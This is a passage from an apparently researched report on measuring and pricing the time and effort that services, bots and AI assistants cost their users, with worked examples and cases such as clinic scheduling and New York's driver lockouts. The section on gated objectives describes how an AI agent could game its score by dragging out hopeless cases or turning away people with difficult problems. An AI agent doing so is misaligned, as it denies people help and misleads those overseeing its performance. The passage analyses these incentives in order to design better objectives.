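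A shorter scale can have one question on each of the three kinds of administrative burden, such as how hard it was to find out what to do, how hard it was to do it, and how stressful the process was. Callers can answer three questions in under a minute, so a service could compare its bot with its staff every month. But the ratings depend on what users expect. A 30-minute wait may seem easy to someone who expected an hour on hold and terrible to someone used to instant answers. If a service became steadily worse and users came to expect this, its ratings might hardly change.

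Oyemike and colleagues designed their own survey because general scales omit some of the work that AI tools create. They define "alignment debt" as the burden on users when an AI system does not fit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. They asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about their challenges or concerns with AI tools, and sorted the answers of the 385 they could classify into four types.

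| Type of burden | Example | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The tool misunderstands the user's accent | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | It needs a stronger internet connection | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | It gives wrong answers or no sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | The user struggles to write prompts | 14.0% |

About 85% of respondents checked AI answers against another source. The share was 91.5% among those with an epistemic problem and 80.8% among the others, which fits the idea that unreliable answers create work. People with poor connections checked slightly less often than others. The difference could be due to chance, but Oyemike and colleagues suggest that checking is harder on a slow connection. If so, measuring effort alone would make these users' burden look lower because they were unable to do the work.

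The survey counts types of burden rather than the time they take, so someone who rephrases a question once a month gets the same score as someone who does it ten times a day. The survey question also prompts people to name a problem. Respondents came mainly through social media and professional networks, and 95% were under 35, so the percentages do not represent all AI users in either country.

### Time-use surveys

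Most measures cover one form or one service, but a person may have to deal with a benefits office, a bank and a hospital in the same week. *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022) reports a survey of 2,243 UK adults about ten areas of life, including tax, bills, debt, health and care. For each area in which they had done any administration, respondents reported how many times they had done particular tasks, how long each usually took and how they felt while doing it.

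Participants spent an average of 59 minutes a day on administration. Those who had dealt with government benefits spent 17 minutes a day on them, but because only 287 people had done so, the average over the whole sample was two minutes. Benefits, debt and tax caused the most negative feelings.

The survey's main weakness is that its results depend on how far back participants were asked to remember. Martin and colleagues randomly asked some about the previous day and others about the previous month. The first group reported 85 minutes a day and the second 32, although both should have had about the same amount to do. Short tasks are easy to forget after a few weeks, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. Applied to the UK's roughly 54 million adults, the two figures give about 28 billion and 11 billion hours a year. The British government's AI Studio cites an estimate of 15 billion,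 which is plausible because it lies between them, but very uncertain because they are so far apart.

Less time spent on administration does not necessarily mean less burden, because a time-use survey records no time for a claim that someone never makes. People in poor health or with little money were more likely than others to be dealing with benefits, but less likely to be dealing with savings or pensions. They may have had nothing to save, or they may have had no patience left after more urgent tasks. In an experiment within the same survey, participants were less likely to say they would claim a benefit or refund when the process was longer or more unpleasant, especially if they were in poor health.

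### Whose costs count, and at what price

Health economists have long had to decide whose costs to include in an evaluation. An evaluation from the health service's point of view counts costs such as staff, drugs and equipment. One from society's point of view also counts unpaid care from relatives and the time patients spend travelling, waiting and receiving treatment.

Counting users' time can reverse a decision. Suppose a nurse's home visit costs the health service £40 and takes almost none of the patient's time, while a hospital appointment costs £15 but takes her three hours. The health service saves £25 by replacing the visit with an appointment. But if her time is worth £10 an hour, the appointment costs society £45, so the home visit is cheaper. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same harm twice, which can happen if their measure of the patient's quality of life already reflects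 how unpleasant the treatment is.

They also need a price for her time. One common method is to use wages, because people could have been working instead. American agencies do this when they convert burden hours into dollars, choosing a wage category that suits the people who fill in the form. In the 2018 review, 76 of the 200 requests gave no such dollar figure. Using wages makes an hour of a cleaner's time cheaper than an hour of a lawyer's, so an agency that wanted to reduce the total dollar cost would simplify the lawyer's form first. Wages are also hard to apply to people who are retired or too ill to work. A single average avoids these problems. Webb values the UK's 15 billion hours at £200 billion, or about £13 an hour for everyone.

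Transport economists have developed the most detailed official prices for time, because saved time often accounts for much of the benefit of a new road or railway. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) sets out the British rules. The department values time using surveys in which people choose between cheaper, slower journeys and faster, more expensive ones. For trips outside working hours, it applies national averages to everyone. It reasons that using each traveller's own willingness to pay, which rises with income, would direct investment to richer areas.

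The guidance sets the value of time spent waiting for public transport at twice that of time on board. This factor comes from a review of more than 130 European estimates. The US Department of Transportation has also assigned special values to walking and waiting time since 1997.

Unreliability has a separate weight, called the "reliability ratio". This is the value of one minute of standard deviation in journey time (roughly the typical distance from the average) divided by the value of one minute of travel. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025), which lists revisions due in May 2026, keeps the ratio at 0.4 for cars and mentions no change to the doubling of waiting time. The department has also published a study updating its values of time and reliability, so the official weights may change.

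### Pricing a wait of unknown length

These weights can give a rough price for time on hold. The calculation doubles the average wait and adds 0.4 minutes for each minute of standard deviation.

| Phone queue | Average wait | Standard deviation | Equivalent minutes of ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits 20 minutes | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Half wait 5 minutes, half wait 35 | 20 | 15 | 46 |
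| 99% wait 5 minutes, 1% wait two hours | 6.2 | 11.4 | 16.9 |

The first two queues have the same average wait, but the uncertainty in the second adds the equivalent of six minutes per caller. At £10 an hour, that is £1 per call, or £1 million for a service that takes a million calls. A manager could compare this with the price of a system that tells callers how long they will wait. If its estimates are usually accurate to within a couple of minutes, most of the uncertainty disappears once callers hear them, even though some people still wait 35 minutes. To price the uncertainty that remains, analysts should measure how much the difference between announced and actual waits varies.

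The third queue has by far the lowest price, although one caller in a hundred spends two hours on hold. The price is an average, so it doesn't show these long waits.

The factor of two comes from passengers at stops and stations, and the ratio of 0.4 from drivers, so neither was designed for telephone queues. Someone on hold at home can put the phone on speaker and wash up, but may have to listen to the same recorded message for an hour. Even for transport, analysts following the guidance test values of leisure time 60% higher and lower, so a price of £10 an hour could be anywhere from £4 to £16.

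A public agency could get better weights from the same kind of survey as the transport department's. It might ask callers to choose between holding for 20 minutes and getting a callback within the next three hours, then vary the times. The answers would show how much a minute of waiting for a callback matters to callers compared with a minute on hold, which was the main uncertainty in the recalculated Social Security wait.

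### A bot and a thousand users

An invented example shows how a service can save its users time overall while making some of them worse off. A thousand people each spend 18 minutes contacting a service, with 10 minutes on hold and 8 talking to staff. The service then introduces a bot, which solves 600 cases in 5 minutes each. The other 400 people spend 12 minutes with the bot before they hold and talk to staff as before, so they spend 30 minutes each.

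In a second version, 50 of those 400 people hang up as soon as the bot puts them in the queue. The service records only the 12 minutes they have already spent.

| | Before the bot | With the bot | With the bot, and 50 give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total recorded user time | 300 hours | 250 hours | 235 hours |
| Average per person | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 14.1 minutes |
| Median | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
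| Slowest tenth of users | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Staff time | 133 hours | 53 hours | 47 hours |
| People without an answer | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If everyone gets an answer, the bot reduces the total time users spend. The 600 people it helps save 130 hours between them, and the other 400 lose 80. If time on hold counts double, the total falls by 32% instead of 17%, because fewer people have to hold. But 400 people now spend two-thirds longer than before, and neither the average nor the median shows this. The service needs to report the longest times separately, for example as the time that the slowest tenth of users spend.

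When 50 people give up, every time-based figure in the table improves or stays the same. If the service leaves those people out of its records, the total falls further, to 225 hours. The number of people who never get an answer therefore has to appear beside the total.

The example also shows why the service should find out what people do next. Suppose the 50 who gave up travel to an office instead. If this takes them more than 78 minutes each, users as a whole spend more time than they did before the bot. Repeat contacts can also cancel the saving, even if nobody gives up. If 100 of the 600 people whose cases the bot "solved" have to return and spend another 30 minutes each, the entire saving of 50 hours is lost, so users save time only if the bot really solves more than five in six of those cases.

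Transport appraisal uses the "rule of a half" to value trips that people stop making. People who still travel bear the whole increase in time and expense. For those who stop, the rule counts half the increase on average, because some would have stopped after a small increase and others almost kept travelling. In the example, the rule counts a loss of 12 minutes for each of the 350 people who persist and 6 minutes for each of the 50 who give up, or 75 hours in all. It counts a loss for people who give up, whereas the service's records show a saving.

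But six minutes is far too little if the person was calling about a missing pension. The rule assumes that people stop making a trip when it is no longer worth the trouble. A caller may hang up because her lunch break is over or because she cannot understand the bot, even though the payment would have been worth days of her time. According to the guidance, the rule can also be inaccurate when costs change greatly, and here they rise by two-thirds. For benefits and other essential services, it would be better to count unfinished cases separately and estimate what each person lost.

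Finally, the table doesn't show who the 400 people are. Suppose that 200 of the thousand users are deaf, have a disability that makes the bot hard to use, or speak the language poorly, and that the bot fails 160 of these 200. Their average time rises from 18 minutes to 25, while the average for everyone else falls to 12.5. The overall average is still 15. If the bot's failures were spread at random, both groups would average 15 minutes, and the case for introducing it would be much stronger.

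The service needs figures for total user time, the slowest users, repeat contacts, unfinished cases and the groups most affected. Combining them into a single price would hide the same differences as the average. Managers could still use a price to compare the bot with other ways of spending money, such as hiring staff to shorten the queue.

### Does measuring burden add to it?

Surveys take up people's time too. The US tax service's surveys of taxpayer burden collect about 202,000 responses a year and take people about 65,000 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). That is about 19 minutes per response, but only about one hour for every 100,000 of the 6.7 billion hours spent on Treasury paperwork. If the surveys helped the agency cut that time by even 0.01%, they would save about ten times as many hours as they take.

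The objection is stronger when an organisation sends a long questionnaire after every contact, but this is rarely necessary. Most services already record when a call starts and ends, whether it was transferred, and whether the same number calls again within a week. Surveying a small random sample of callers can supply the rest. If a service takes a million calls of 18 minutes each, its callers spend 300,000 hours on the phone. Asking 2,000 of them three questions would take about 33 hours in total and would estimate the share of unsolved problems to within about two percentage points, if those who answer are typical.

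Survey respondents often will not be representative, because the people who had the worst time may have hung up before the survey. Staff could call back a random sample of those who gave up, ask what happened and offer to solve the problem in the same call, so that taking part would reduce their burden. Following someone from a bot to a local office is more intrusive, since it means linking records that she may have expected to stay separate. The service could ask for permission and do this for a few hundred people instead of everyone.

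American agencies face another obstacle, because the Paperwork Reduction Act also applies to surveys about paperwork. The budget office has acknowledged that the time needed for approval sometimes deters agencies from running these surveys. Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that the public comment process is rarely effective and causes enormous delays, which lead agencies to postpone or abandon useful research. An agency can avoid some of the delay with a "generic clearance", which approves a plan for many similar, voluntary surveys in advance.

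The law also gives agencies a reason not to study their users' difficulties too closely. The hours people spend on a survey count towards an agency's official burden, as do any learning costs the agency adds to its estimates because of the survey. The budget office warned in 2022 that more complete estimates could be higher. An agency that investigates its users' difficulties may therefore appear more burdensome than one that doesn't, unless its reports separate newly discovered hours from newly imposed ones.

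## Objectives that include the user's costs

A service that measures its users' time and effort can also include both in its objective. It can assign a value to users' time, limit how long the slowest cases may take, or give no credit for a case until the person's problem is solved. Researchers and regulators have tried versions of each, and the results depend heavily on what the new objective leaves out.

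### A price on users' time

We can compare two designs for the invented bot that serves a thousand people. In design A, everyone has to go through the bot. It solves 600 cases in 5 minutes each, and the other 400 people each spend 12 minutes with it, 10 on hold and 8 with staff. In design B, people can leave the bot after 2 minutes. If all 400 people it cannot help do so, along with 100 impatient people it would have helped, these 500 people spend 20 minutes each.

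| | Design A | Design A, and 50 give up | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reach staff | 400 | 350 | 500 |
| Staff hours | 53.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| User hours | 250 | 235 | 208.3 |
| Slowest tenth of users | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Staff cost at $40 an hour | $2,133 | $1,867 | $2,667 |
| Staff cost plus user time at $15 an hour | $5,883 | $5,392 | $5,792 |

A provider that looks only at staff cost prefers A, which is $533 cheaper. To take users into account, it can minimise

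C + pT

where C is the provider's cost, T is the number of hours users spend, and p is the price of a user's hour. Design B saves users 41.7 hours, so it has the lower total whenever p is above $12.80 (533 divided by 41.7).

That threshold depends on the assumptions. If a minute on hold counts double, as a minute at a bus stop does in British transport appraisal, B's advantage shrinks to the equivalent of 25 hours because more people wait on hold in B, and the threshold rises to $21.33. The example also assumes that the provider adds enough staff to keep the hold at 10 minutes. If it doesn't, and the hold in design B grows to 15 minutes, users save no time.

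Each of the 400 people the bot could not help saves 10 minutes, but each of the 100 who left too early loses 15. Telling people at the start what the bot can solve should reduce the number who leave too early.

Putting a price on users' time works badly when people give up. If 50 people in design A hang up as soon as they reach the queue, the total drops to $5,392, which is lower than design B's total even though those people have no answer. The provider can correct this by adding a charge for each unsolved case. Any charge above $8 makes B the better design again, and a missing pension payment would justify a far higher charge.

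### A cap on the slowest cases

With a cap on users' time, nobody has to put a price on an hour of it. The provider minimises C subject to L ≤ m, where L is the average time taken by the slowest tenth of users and m is the limit. If the limit is 25 minutes, the provider has to choose design B, even if it places no value on users' time.

Setting the limit too low can raise both staff costs and the total time users spend. A limit of 18 minutes, which might seem fair because everyone spent that long before the bot, rules out both designs. The provider would have to go back to having staff answer every call. That takes $5,333 of staff time, twice as much as design B, and users as a whole spend 92 hours more.

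A cap also gives the provider no reason to improve anything already within the limit. Suppose it switches to a cheaper bot that takes 15 minutes to solve a problem instead of 5. In design B, users would spend another 83 hours in total, but the slowest tenth would still spend 20 minutes.

The wording of a target can make things worse for people who have already waited longest. If nine in ten people must finish within 25 minutes, a caller who has spent 26 minutes has already missed the target, and the provider does best to serve newer callers first. If the target is instead based on the average time of the slowest tenth, the provider still has a reason to help her, because that average keeps rising while she waits.

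### No credit until the problem is solved

A gated objective gives a case no credit unless the person's problem is solved. One simple version scores each case as

S × (1 − t/60)

where S is 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if not, and t is the number of minutes the user spends, up to an hour. Design A averages 0.75 on this score, falling to 0.73 if 50 people give up, and design B averages 0.79. People who hang up now lower the score instead of raising it. Han and colleagues adapted RideWay's similar gate from a measure for robot navigation, which gives a robot credit only if it arrives and takes some away for a roundabout route.

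The gate has its own weakness, because a failed case scores zero however much of the user's time it takes. Suppose an agent has spent 10 minutes on a problem and has a 5% chance of solving it in another 40. If it sends the person to the right office now, it scores zero. Its expected score from continuing is slightly above zero, so it continues. Charging for the user's time whether or not the case is solved fixes this. If a solution is worth $50 and the user's time is worth $15 an hour, another 40 minutes costs $10 for an expected gain of $2.50, so the agent should stop.

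The average also has to include everyone who got in touch. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by turning away people with difficult problems before their cases count.

Someone also has to define "solved". For a benefits agency, a correct refusal must count as a solution, or the agent would be rewarded for approving people who don't qualify. The person may not know for weeks whether an answer was right, so the agency needs to check a sample of cases later.

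A provider can combine these parts by minimising C + pT + fN subject to L ≤ m, where N is the number of unsolved cases and f is the charge for each. This objective is harder to explain to managers than an average wait, and it requires judgements about p, f and m that people will dispute.

### Clinic schedules that already counted waiting

An objective can include users' time and still produce bad results for some of them, as in scheduling software for medical clinics. Clinics often book more patients than they can see, because some won't come. The software predicts each patient's chance of turning up, then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime.

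In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain how this affects Black patients in the United States, who are more likely to have low incomes and, partly as a result, to miss appointments. In their example, five patients share four half-hour slots. The cheapest schedule puts two patients with a low predicted chance of coming in the same slot and a third in the next slot. Suppose each of these three has a 50% chance of coming. Any who come will wait an average of 7.5 minutes. The patient in the last slot waits only if all three come, for an average of 3.75 minutes, and the patient in the first slot never waits.

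In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) report that such schedules would make Black patients at a large specialty clinic wait about 30% longer than others. They used simulated and real data to compare several ways to close the gap.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions and objective | About 30% | None |
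| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without data such as postcode or employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

The last method keeps the predictions and changes only the part of the objective that covers waiting. The software minimises idle time, overtime and the waits of the group that would otherwise wait longest, rather than the waits of all patients. This nearly eliminates the gap and lowers schedule quality by 1%, so many schedules are almost equally good for the clinic but very different for particular patients. Removing data from the predictions works less well, because a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race.

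The method requires the software to use patients' race, which some clinics may be reluctant to allow. Shanklin and colleagues note that American law restricts the use of race in lending, housing and hiring but had not regulated it in health care. They consider the version that protects individuals a reasonable alternative, but Samorani and colleagues conclude that methods ignoring race fail to be both efficient and fair.

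The comparison is strong evidence about the schedules but weaker evidence about what would happen to patients over time. People who have waited longer may be less willing to come back. If shorter waits made them more likely to attend, the predictions would change, and the benefit could be larger than the table shows.

### Training a model to save its user effort

Developers can also include the user's effort in the reward that trains a language model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. Their reward for a whole conversation is

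R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

where "success" measures how well the result meets the user's goal, "tokens" counts the text the user reads and writes, λ sets the size of the penalty, and "engagement" is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model.

A penalty on text could teach a model to stop asking questions. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues have a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply, and they score the reply by the average reward of the resulting conversations. A short question can then score higher than a long answer that the user would have to correct.

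Suppose an answer takes 800 tokens, a clarifying question and its reply take 60, and a wrong answer leads to another 850 tokens of correction. If half of the model's immediate answers would be wrong, answering at once takes 1,225 tokens on average and asking first takes 860. If only 5% would be wrong, answering at once takes about 843, so the model should not ask. The two approaches take the same number of tokens when about 7% of immediate answers would be wrong.

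In one example, a simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The original model assumed the program should also convert the text to lower case and delete common words. The user had to correct it, and the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, then produced a correct program.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model, and 15.6% less than those with a version that had only been told to ask questions. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher. The study does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the reward also included success and engagement. Nor could it show whether the trained model would have let people finish sooner, because participants had to exchange at least eight turns with the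 assistant.

Another test measured how well the model chose when to ask. Without further training, it answered questions about short texts, some of which were ambiguous.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | 16% | 53% |
| Asked for clarification when the question was clear | 10% | 28% |

The training therefore didn't suppress necessary questions, but it added many unnecessary ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users are unclear. If 100 requests in 1,000 are ambiguous, the trained model asks about 37 additional useful questions and 163 additional needless ones. One participant in the writing study complained that the model had asked for information they had already given.

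The penalty also stops growing at 1. If λ is set so that a conversation reaches this limit at 5,000 tokens, a conversation of 20,000 tokens receives the same penalty. Wu and colleagues limited the penalty to keep it in balance with the rest of the reward, but the limit removes the model's incentive to shorten the longest conversations, where the user's burden is greatest.

### New York's price on drivers' waiting

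New York City's pay rule for Uber and Lyft drivers shows how companies can respond when a regulator makes them pay for a cost they used to ignore. Drivers are workers rather than users of a service, but they were in a similar position because the companies paid them for carrying passengers and not for the time between trips. A study found that 85% of them earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), which regulates the industry.

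From 2019 the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission required a minimum payment to drivers for each trip, based on time and distance and divided by the "utilization rate", the share of their logged-in time that drivers spend with passengers. The commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives the example of a trip worth $20 before the adjustment. If drivers carry passengers for half of their logged-in time, the company has to pay $20 ÷ 50%, or $40. Each trip therefore costs the company more when drivers spend more time waiting.

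The commission expected companies to reduce waiting, mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. Instead, the companies kept adding drivers and, in 2019 and 2024, locked drivers out of the apps at quiet times. A driver who could not log in was still waiting for work, but her time no longer counted in the utilization rate. In testimony recorded by citymeetings.nyc's *driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025), the commission's chair, David Do, said that the main purpose of the 2024 lockouts was to inflate that rate.

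A detail of the rule made this especially profitable. If the rate for the whole industry was at least 53% in one year, companies could calculate the next year's pay as if it were 58%. Otherwise, they had to use the actual rate. Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520, a rate of 52%. The $20 trip then pays $38.46. If the companies lock drivers out for 20 of the idle hours, or 2% of their logged-in time, the rate rises to 520 ÷ 980, or 53.1%, and the same trip pays $34.48, about 10% less.

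According to amNewYork, the drivers' union said members had reported losing up to 25% of their income to lockouts. The union had an interest in the dispute, and the figure is the upper end of what drivers reported, so it is weak evidence of the typical loss.

The commission adopted a revised rule in June 2025, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). The rule set the rate at 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, using data from the most recent 12 months without lockouts. Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must let her keep accepting trips for 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

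The fixed rate removes most of the reason for lockouts, but it also removes the original incentive to keep drivers busy. If companies take on so many drivers that only 45% of logged-in time is with passengers, the minimum payment per trip stays the same and drivers' hourly pay falls by about 16%. The commission will publish the actual rates and can change the fixed ones through a public process, which will replace the automatic yearly updates, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Drivers therefore depend on the commission to notice such a change and adjust the fixed rates.

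Uber and Lyft argued that the new access rules interfered improperly with their business. Lyft warned that higher pay and falling demand would lead to too many drivers, higher fares and eventually less work. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence that they had come true.

The city's minimum pay for food delivery workers has had a similar history. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that it raised wages but did not stop apps from deactivating workers' accounts. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that large apps have also used a third-party company to get around the pay rule. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems would suggest, adding one omitted cost to an objective does not protect people from the others.

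### Companies that gain from hassle, and limits set by law

All of these designs need someone who wants to use them. In the earlier complaints department example, a company saved $2,000 because 50 of 100 customers with valid claims accepted a $10 voucher instead of the $50 they were owed. The company would not choose an objective that eliminated this saving.

Even if a regulator charged the company for customers' time, the company might not change its behaviour. The customers who persisted had about $1,000 worth of trouble, so the company would pay that charge and still keep $1,000 of the $2,000 it saved. The regulator would also have to charge it for the $40 that each of the other 50 customers never received, bringing the total to $3,000, which is more than the saving. In practice, a regulator would struggle to find out who had given up on a valid claim, which is one reason to limit what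 companies may do instead of charging them for the burden.

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, sets several such limits. It covers basic services (such as energy, water, transport and post), large companies in other sectors, and the central government and its agencies. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. According to the text in Spain's government gazette (BOE, 2025), a company may not rely on automated answering alone. A customer talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any moment, and 95% of such requests must get an answer in less than three minutes on average.

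This law would therefore prohibit design A, which forces people through the bot, and design B, which makes them wait 2 minutes before they can leave. Suppose the same 500 people leave the bot at once and hold for 3 minutes instead of 10. Users then spend 133 hours, 75 fewer than in design B. At $15 an hour, the time saved is worth $1,125, the cost of 28 staff hours. On these figures, the rule is worthwhile if the provider can shorten the queue with fewer than 28 extra staff hours, and if not many more people leave a bot that could have helped them because they can do so at once.

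The three-minute limit has the usual weakness of a cap. If a company may average the waits for the quickest 95 of every 100 calls, it could answer 60 at once and 35 after seven minutes, for an average of 2.6 minutes, and leave the last five on hold for an hour. A stricter reading of the limit wouldn't protect those five either. But the company is not allowed to cut them off for waiting too long, and it must prioritize older and disabled callers.

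Other provisions block some of the ways a company could improve its figures without helping anyone. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask to speak to a person. A company may not close a case merely because its own deadline has passed, or survey a customer's satisfaction before resolving the case. It must answer most complaints within 15 working days and billing complaints within five days, and it may not send generic replies. An outside auditor must check each year that the company's quality figures are within 5% of their true values, though the financial sector is exempt from this requirement.

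The law also forbids companies to earn additional income from customer service at customers' expense. This clearly covers expensive phone lines. It is less clear that it covers the complaints department, where the company earns nothing from the contact but keeps money it owes.

As of early December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply in full. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives them 12 months to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026), so the deadline is 28 December 2026. Business guides from the autumn still described the deadline as upcoming, including Salvador's *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (2026) and El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026). California's 15-minute limit on reaching a person begins a few days later, in January 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well either limit works once companies have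 to meet it.

Some limits apply to a single barrier. A change to Catalan law, published in BOE (2025), bars public offices from requiring appointments and allows them to offer appointments only to improve in-person service. This helps people who cannot use the booking system. It may also lengthen the queue at the door, and unless the office measures that queue, its figures will again leave out the time people spend waiting.
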